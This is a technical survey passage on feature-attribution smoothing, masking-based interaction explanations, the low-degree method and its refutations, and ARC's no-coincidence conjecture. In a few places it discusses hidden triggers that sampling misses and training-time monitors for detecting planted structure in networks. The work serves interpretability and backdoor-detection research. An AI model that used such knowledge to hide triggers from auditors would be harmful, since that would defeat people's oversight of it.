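Random deletion can also be part of the model. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) replaces a classifier's output with its average over random deletions of the input, to guarantee that small changes to the visible input don't change the answer. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses Fourier analysis to explain why this averaging helps.

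Suppose each part still in the prompt is kept with probability λ in a further round of deletion. An interaction that requires k particular parts to be present then keeps a fraction λᵏ of its strength. With λ = 1/2, the effect of a single part is halved and a five-part interaction is divided by 32. In the Fourier expansion, this smoothing moves weight from each set of parts to its subsets.

The variable aᵢ is 1 if passage i is present and 0 if not. The two-passage score is a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂, and smoothing with λ = 1/2 turns it into a₁/2 + a₂/2 − a₁a₂/4. Smoothing reduces the interaction term's share of the variance from one third to 1/19, so an additive fit explains about 95% of the variance. It also lowers the score on the full prompt from 1 to 3/4, because both passages are sometimes deleted. A low-degree estimate is more accurate for the smoothed model than for the original, but the smoothed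 model gives different outputs.

Jin and colleagues also show that smoothing multiplies the total size of the coefficients at degree k and above by at most the probability that k or more of the n parts are kept. With 100 parts and λ = 1/2, that probability is almost 1 until k approaches 50, so the bound guarantees little shrinkage for interactions of five or ten parts, even though those may shrink a lot.

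The older guarantees cover every possible addition to an explanation, but only up to 1/(2λ) parts, or two when λ = 1/4. Jin and colleagues instead use random sampling to estimate the fraction of additions that leave the prediction unchanged. About 1,060 random additions are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, regardless of prompt length. This works on the original model, without smoothing. In their experiments, mild smoothing with λ of at least 1/2 generally made predictions more stable, including those of RoBERTa on tweets, and transformers lost accuracy only gradually.

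### Limits of masking

Each expansion describes one model on one prompt. On the same altered trolley problem, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had about the same accuracy as GPT-4o mini, but SPEX found different interactions, including one among the words "you haven't yet". Averaging over many prompts would require a new expansion for each one, whereas sampling can run the model once per prompt.

The choice of masks matters just as much. If we delete each of 1,000 words with probability 1/2, nearly every mask keeps between 450 and 550 words, and the full prompt almost never comes up. Suppose the model's answer to the full prompt depends on 20 particular words all being present. As with the 20-sign trigger, probably none of 40,000 random masks would keep all 20. A sparse fit could then have almost perfect faithfulness and still omit the interaction that determines the answer people see.

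Half-deleted text is unlike what language models normally read, so some of the measured interactions may come from the model's response to damaged sentences. Masking whole passages should cause less damage than masking individual words, but the coefficients then can't show which words within a passage matter.

A few coefficients are enough only for some tasks and some choices of basis functions. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the function is not sparse, and on some DROP and HotpotQA prompts it left more than 40% of the variance unexplained. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) combines terms that require all of several words with terms that require at least one of them, so two redundant passages need one term instead of four Fourier coefficients. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses the same kind of expansion to compare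 language models, but checks it against all 2ⁿ masks of a prompt's n parts, which is feasible only when n is small. It cites earlier findings that interactions among many words are less stable and more likely to reflect overfitting.

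## Planted structure and the low-degree method

Researchers use the *low-degree method* to predict whether any fast algorithm can find structure hidden in random data. Degree here means degree in the data, which is the number of observed values that a test or estimator multiplies together. When an estimator takes a network's weights as input, the weights are the data, and any structure they gained from training is the hidden structure.

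### A hidden clique

The standard example is the *planted clique* problem. In a graph with n vertices, each pair is connected with probability 1/2. In the planted version, about k vertices are also chosen at random and every pair of them is connected, which makes them a *clique*. The task is to tell from the graph alone which version produced it (detection) or to find the chosen vertices (recovery).

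Cliques that arise by chance have at most about 2 log₂ n vertices, or 27 when n = 10,000. An exhaustive search can therefore find any planted clique noticeably larger than that, but it takes time n^O(log n). According to Wein, the best known polynomial-time algorithms need the planted clique's size k to be at least some fixed fraction of √n (here √n = 100), and decades of work have not produced a better one.

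Counting edges gives a threshold of this order. A planted clique adds about k²/4 edges, because half of its pairs would have been connected anyway. The number of edges in a random graph has a standard deviation of about n/(2√2), or 3,536 for n = 10,000. In a graph of that size, a clique of 200 vertices adds nearly 10,000 edges, which is easy to notice, while a clique of 50 adds about 600, less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

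### The low-degree likelihood ratio

Record each pair of vertices as a sign, +1 if there is an edge and −1 if there isn't, and let Y be the whole list of signs. Call the random graph's distribution Q and the planted one P. The *likelihood ratio*

L(Y) = P(Y)/Q(Y)

says how much more likely the planted version is to produce Y. Comparing L with a threshold is the best possible test, but computing L means adding up the contributions of every possible clique.

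Under Q the signs are fair and independent, so L has a Fourier expansion. Its coefficient on a set S of pairs is E_Q[L · Y_S], which equals E_P[Y_S], the average of the product of those signs in the planted graph. Dropping all terms above degree D gives the *low-degree likelihood ratio*, L^≤D. By Parseval's identity, its squared norm is

‖L^≤D‖² = Σ E_P[Y_S]²,

where the sum runs over all sets of at most D pairs. The empty set always contributes 1.

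This norm is also the largest value of E_P[f]/√E_Q[f²] that any polynomial f of degree at most D can reach. If it stays bounded as n grows, no such polynomial can separate the two distributions cleanly, with means many standard deviations apart. If D also grows faster than log n, the low-degree method predicts that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell P from Q with error probability tending to zero. Low-degree polynomials thus serve as a proxy for all polynomial-time algorithms, as *Spectral Planting and the Hardness of Refuting Cuts, Colorability, and Communities* (Bandeira, Banks and colleagues, 2020) explains.

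The cutoff near log n comes from algorithms that look for an unusually large eigenvalue of a matrix. Suppose a random 10,000-by-10,000 symmetric matrix has all its eigenvalues between −1 and 1, and the planted structure adds one at 1.1. The sum of the 98th powers of the eigenvalues is a polynomial of degree 98 in the matrix entries. The ordinary eigenvalues contribute at most 10,000 to this sum, and the planted one contributes about 11,400. The power needed for the planted eigenvalue to outweigh the rest grows in proportion to log n. For longer running times, the method matches degree D with time of roughly n^D, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

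### The sum for planted cliques

To keep the calculation simple, let each vertex join the clique independently with probability k/n. Take a set of pairs that touches t vertices. If all t are in the clique, every sign in the set is +1. Otherwise at least one sign is still a fair coin flip, so the product averages zero. The coefficient is therefore (k/n)^t, and its square is (k/n)^2t. There are about nᵗ/t! ways to choose t vertices, so each pattern of edges on t labeled vertices contributes about

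(k²/n)ᵗ / t!.

Two vertices allow one pattern, a single edge. Three vertices allow four, the triangle and three paths. Writing r for k²/n and counting every pattern with up to three edges gives

‖L^≤3‖² − 1 ≈ r²/2 + 2r³/3 + 19r⁴/24 + r⁵/4 + r⁶/48.

| Clique size, n = 10,000 | k²/n | Degree 1 only | Degrees 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 4 | 8 | 595 |

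The degree-1 column is the edge count again. A clique of 200 shifts it by about 2.8 standard deviations, and 2.8² is about 8.

If k grows more slowly than √n by some power of n, then (k²/n)ᵗ shrinks quickly as t increases. But the number of patterns on t vertices grows to almost 2^(t(t−1)/2), which would eventually outweigh that decrease if the degree were unlimited. This is expected, because exhaustive search can detect cliques far smaller than √n. Limiting the degree keeps the sum small. Wein reports that no polynomial separates the two versions even weakly if its degree is of lower order than (log n/log log n)². This bound is close to the best possible, since a clique just large enough to stand out has about log n vertices and (log n)² edges, and a polynomial of degree about (log n)² can check for it.

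### The low-degree conjecture

The low-degree method grew out of research on sum-of-squares algorithms, a family of convex optimization methods. Hopkins and Steurer applied it to finding communities in networks in 2017, and Hopkins stated a precise conjecture in 2018. In *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019), Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira named the method and developed the version based on the norm of the low-degree likelihood ratio.

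Hopkins's conjecture has four conditions:

- The data contain one value for every group of m objects out of n, such as every pair of vertices, and under Q these values are independent.
- Relabeling the n objects leaves P unchanged.
- The norm of L^≤D stays bounded for some D of at least (log n)^(1+c), where c is a positive constant.
- The planted data are noisy: after drawing them from P, we replace each value, with a small fixed probability ε, by a fresh draw from Q.

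The conjecture says that no polynomial-time algorithm can then distinguish the noisy planted data from Q with an error probability tending to zero.

Noise multiplies a degree-d coefficient of L by (1 − ε)^d. At a noise rate of 1%, a product of ten signs keeps 90% of its average, while a product of 1,000 signs keeps about 0.004%. An algorithm that depends on a few long products should therefore fail. Planted clique doesn't meet the noise condition, since a clique with missing edges is no longer a clique. The conjecture strictly covers only a noisy version of the problem, in which the hidden set is unusually well connected.

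The strongest support for the method is its record. Wein lists dozens of problems, from community detection to group testing, where low-degree polynomials appear to succeed and fail under the same conditions as the best known fast algorithms. For planted problems, it's usually enough to calculate a sum like the one above.

### Estimating a hidden quantity

Detection can be much easier than recovery. If the hidden set is only denser than the rest of the graph, the total number of edges may reveal that it exists without revealing where it is. Schramm and Wein (2020), in *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials*, therefore developed a version for estimation. Let s be the hidden quantity, such as 1 if vertex 1 belongs to the clique and 0 otherwise. The low-degree minimum mean squared error is

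MMSE_≤D = the smallest value of E[(f(Y) − s)²] over polynomials f of degree at most D.

The constant answer k/n has an error of about k/n, or 0.005 for a clique of 50 among 10,000 vertices. To recover the whole clique reliably, the error has to be well below 1/n, which is 0.0001 in this example. When k is smaller than √n by a power of n, polynomials of degree up to nearly (log n)² do almost no better than the constant answer. When k is larger than √n by a power of n, polynomials of constant degree can reduce the error below any chosen power of 1/n. Detection and recovery therefore have the same threshold for planted clique.

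### Exceptions without noise

Suppose there are n = 10,000 unknown signs and 20,000 equations, each giving the product of three randomly chosen unknowns. In the planted version, some assignment satisfies every equation. In the null version, the right-hand sides are random, and almost certainly no assignment does. Gaussian elimination quickly distinguishes the two versions, but low-degree polynomials need on the order of n^1.5 equations, which is a million here.

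In the planted version, the product of several right-hand sides is always +1 if every unknown appears an even number of times in those equations, because the unknowns cancel. Otherwise the product averages zero. When there are few equations, only large sets of them cancel this way. Gaussian elimination finds such sets easily, but it relies on parities of very high degree, which even slight noise destroys. Researchers believe the noisy problem is hard below about n^1.5 equations.

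Lattice algorithms, which search for short combinations of vectors, give similar exceptions. One task is finding a vector with entries of ±1 hidden in a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space. Low-degree polynomials work only when d is well below √n, but a lattice algorithm works for every d up to n − 1. The lattice algorithm also fails once there is a little noise.

*Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2020) shows that requiring noise is not enough to make the conjecture true. In a suitable error-correcting code, the bits of a random codeword (an encoded message) are k-wise independent for k proportional to n, so no polynomial of degree below k can distinguish the codeword from random bits. But a decoder can still recognize the codeword after noise has changed a small fraction of its bits. This example violates only the conjecture's symmetry condition,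 because the decoder depends on the order of the bits.

Holmgren and Wein's other example uses real-valued data and meets all of Hopkins's conditions as he wrote them. A real number can store a block of information in its digits, including the block's position in the codeword, so shuffling the numbers doesn't destroy the codeword. Replacing a few numbers leaves most blocks intact. Holmgren and Wein proposed instead adding a little Gaussian noise to every number, which corrupts the stored digits.

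### The refutations of 2025 and 2026

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refutes the repaired conjecture. It constructs a random graph with full symmetry and noise whose low-degree likelihood ratio is exactly 1 up to a degree close to n. The general form of the conjecture therefore predicts that detection would take nearly exponential time, but an algorithm detects the structure in time n^O(log n).

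The graph contains about 2 log₂ n hidden special vertices. For roughly half the vertices, the edges to these special vertices encode two numbers in binary, α and p(α), where p is a random polynomial over a finite field. Because p has high degree, any small collection of its values looks random. The algorithm tries every choice of special vertices, reads the pairs, and runs a decoder that can recover p even if most pairs are wrong. With 10,000 vertices, each pair takes 28 bits, so 1% noise leaves about three quarters of the pairs intact.

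Buhai and colleagues also found a case where low-degree polynomials miss an eigenvalue. The null matrix has no positive eigenvalues, while the planted matrix has one that is slightly positive. The largest eigenvalue distinguishes the two matrices even with noise, but polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/3) can't because the gap is too small. This shows that low-degree polynomials don't capture every eigenvalue method, but it doesn't refute Hopkins's conjecture, since the entries of the null matrix are not independent.

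These results left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could beat the prediction under all of Hopkins's conditions. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) proved that one can. In Mao's graph, every vertex has a hidden label of about log n bits. Polynomials in these bits, computed modulo 2, turn the label into a longer vector, and a random rule that is linear in each vector determines whether two vertices share an edge. Mao chose the labels so that any small group of vectors is linearly independent. Every small set of edges is then exactly uniform, so the low-degree likelihood ratio is 1 up to a degree of order (log n)², or any higher fixed power of log n.

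The test picks about log n reference vertices and √n others. For each of the others, it lists the edges to the reference vertices, along with products of a limited number of these edges. In a random graph, the √n lists are almost certainly linearly independent. In the planted graph, every entry is a low-degree polynomial in the hidden label. There are too few linearly independent polynomials of that kind for all the lists to be independent, and Gaussian elimination detects the dependence. The test takes order n² time, proportional to the size of the graph, and works at any sufficiently small fixed noise rate.

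Mao developed the proof with OpenAI's models. According to GPT 5.4, an earlier approach could not combine full symmetry with efficient decoding. Several rounds of discussion with GPT 5.6 led to the final construction and the rank argument, and GPT 6 helped reduce the running time. Mao checked and simplified all the proofs.

Both refutations work despite the noise condition because their algebraic relations involve only about log n entries at a time. Noise leaves a block of that size untouched with a probability that shrinks only as a small power of 1/n, so enough blocks survive to make the structure detectable. The noise condition still excludes the usual Gaussian elimination and lattice attacks, which depend on long exact relations. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should also exclude algebraic structure that remains efficiently detectable after noise, but nobody has found a natural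 condition that does this.

Some narrower versions of the conjecture are theorems. For n-bit strings where the order of the bits doesn't matter, Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, proved that if the low-degree norm is close to 1 up to a degree of order log n, no test of any kind can detect the planted structure after noise. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) also proves this case. It is much easier than the graph case because only the number of 1s can carry information.

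Hsieh and colleagues proved that, for symmetric matrices with Gaussian entries, the signed count of any fixed small subgraph, such as a triangle, has almost the same distribution with and without the noisy planted structure. This is stronger than equal averages, since distributions with the same average can still be easy to tell apart. Ruling out eigenvalue methods would require the same result for subgraphs with about log n vertices.

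Researchers still use the method as a guide. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026), which appeared a month after Mao's refutation, treats low-degree failure as convincing evidence of hardness for natural problems. Buhai and colleagues are more cautious about new problems, especially in cryptography, where nobody has spent decades looking for a better algorithm. A designer may also build in the kind of algebraic structure for which the method gives wrong predictions.

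### Learning one hidden direction

The two senses of degree both appear in the problem of learning a single neuron. The input x consists of n standard Gaussians, w is an unknown unit vector, and the label is y = g(w·x) for a known function g. The learner must find w from example pairs (x, y).

If g = He₃, the information exponent (the lowest positive degree in g's Hermite expansion) is 3, so y is uncorrelated with every linear or quadratic function of x. Gradient descent on squared error with fresh examples depends on such correlations and takes about n² steps here, ignoring logarithmic factors.

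A learner may do better by transforming the labels first. Let z = w·x and y = z³ − 3z. Then

E[y³ · z] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324,

so the average of y³x over many examples points along w. The *generative exponent* is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. It is 1 for He₃. It is 2 for He₂ and He₄, because z and −z give the same label and no transformation can create a linear term.

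For other functions, no transformation of this kind works. One example is g(z) = z²·exp(−z²), which has generative exponent 4. Each label below the maximum comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above, and their probabilities balance so that z² − 1 averages exactly zero given the label.

In 2024, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien, Lee and Bruna showed that when the generative exponent g* is at least 2, low-degree polynomials need about n^(g*/2) examples, where n is the number of inputs. They also found an efficient algorithm that needs about that many. With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to n is enough. For n = 10,000 and g* = 4, that means tens of thousands of examples, compared with on the order of 100 million for the efficient algorithm. Wein counts this result among the low-degree method's successes.

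Both exponents measure how hard it is to find the weight vector w from examples, not how hard it is to estimate the neuron's mean output. Anyone who has w can compute that mean with a one-dimensional integral, however high the exponents are.

### Estimators that read random weights

The estimation version applies to random networks if we let Y be the weights and s the expected output. If someone proved that no polynomial in the weights, up to a degree well above log n, does better than a constant guess, the low-degree method would predict that no fast estimator does better either, on average over random networks.

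No such bound can hold for the networks in the theorems of Wu and colleagues. These networks have a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, so the exact expected output is a polynomial of fixed degree in the weights. With L hidden layers of units that square their inputs, followed by a linear output, the degree is 2^(L+1) − 1, which is 3 for one hidden layer and 31 for four. The problem therefore counts as easy under the low-degree method. But ARC asks whether an estimator can take time n/ε² where sampling takes n²/ε², and Wein writes that degree doesn't seem to track running time at such a fine scale.

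Sampling also limits which lower bounds are possible, because N runs give a variance-normalized error of 1/N on any network. A prediction that no polynomial-time estimator succeeds can therefore be correct only if the expected outputs of different networks differ by too little to detect with polynomially many samples.

Very deep, very wide networks with zero-mean activations may be like this, because their outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. If the outputs on all 2ⁿ sign inputs were fully independent, their average would typically be about 2^(−n/2) times the size of a single output. Beating the constant guess of zero might then be hard. But sampling couldn't beat it in polynomial time either, so this hardness would not contradict the matching sampling principle.

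A low-degree lower bound applies even less to one particular trained network, because it concerns an average over a known distribution of instances. For any single network, some trivial program prints the right answer, just as some program prints the location of any one clique. Trained weights also depend on one another in ways that nobody can write down as a simple distribution, so there is usually no P for which to compute the norm.

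The bound also assumes that the estimator has only the weights. In Winer's plan for ARC, a monitor watches training and gives the estimator advice about the structure that training adds. Such advice can remove the difficulty entirely. For example, a clique of 50 among 10,000 vertices is below the √n threshold of 100, but a list of its members takes only about 700 bits, and verifying it requires checking only 1,225 pairs. The probability that a random graph contains any clique of that size is below 10⁻²³⁰, so a list that passes the check is overwhelming evidence that the clique was planted. Finding the clique from the graph alone is hard, as is finding a hidden trigger whose pattern the estimator doesn't know.

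### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is about whether very unlikely properties always come with such a list or some other short explanation. It concerns random *reversible circuits*, which map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings and never map two inputs to the same output. The unlikely property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

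For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros. If their outputs were independent and random, about 1,024 of them would also end in ten zeros, and the probability that none did would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. One counterexample shows that a circuit lacks the property, but confirming the property by brute force requires checking all 2²⁰ inputs, and that number quadruples each time n grows by 1.

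As Dunbar and Aaronson state it, the conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation as input. The verifier must accept some explanation for every circuit with the property, and reject all explanations for at least 99% of random circuits. It can therefore be wrong on up to 1% of random circuits, which is vastly more than the share that have the property. This means that pointing out some structure that most random circuits lack can be enough, even if it doesn't prove that the circuit has the property.

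Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for random neural networks with zero-mean activations, in which the unlikely property is that no input in a chosen set makes every output negative. They argue that the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behavior leaves detectable structure inside a model, which would make interpretability more feasible. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them in AI models too.

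The conjecture is only that explanations exist. The 50-vertex clique has a short explanation that no known fast algorithm can find, so proving the conjecture would not give ARC a way to find explanations in a finished network. A low-degree lower bound for finding explanations would not refute the conjecture. Even if the conjecture is true, ARC may have to obtain explanations during training, when the structure first appears in the weights.
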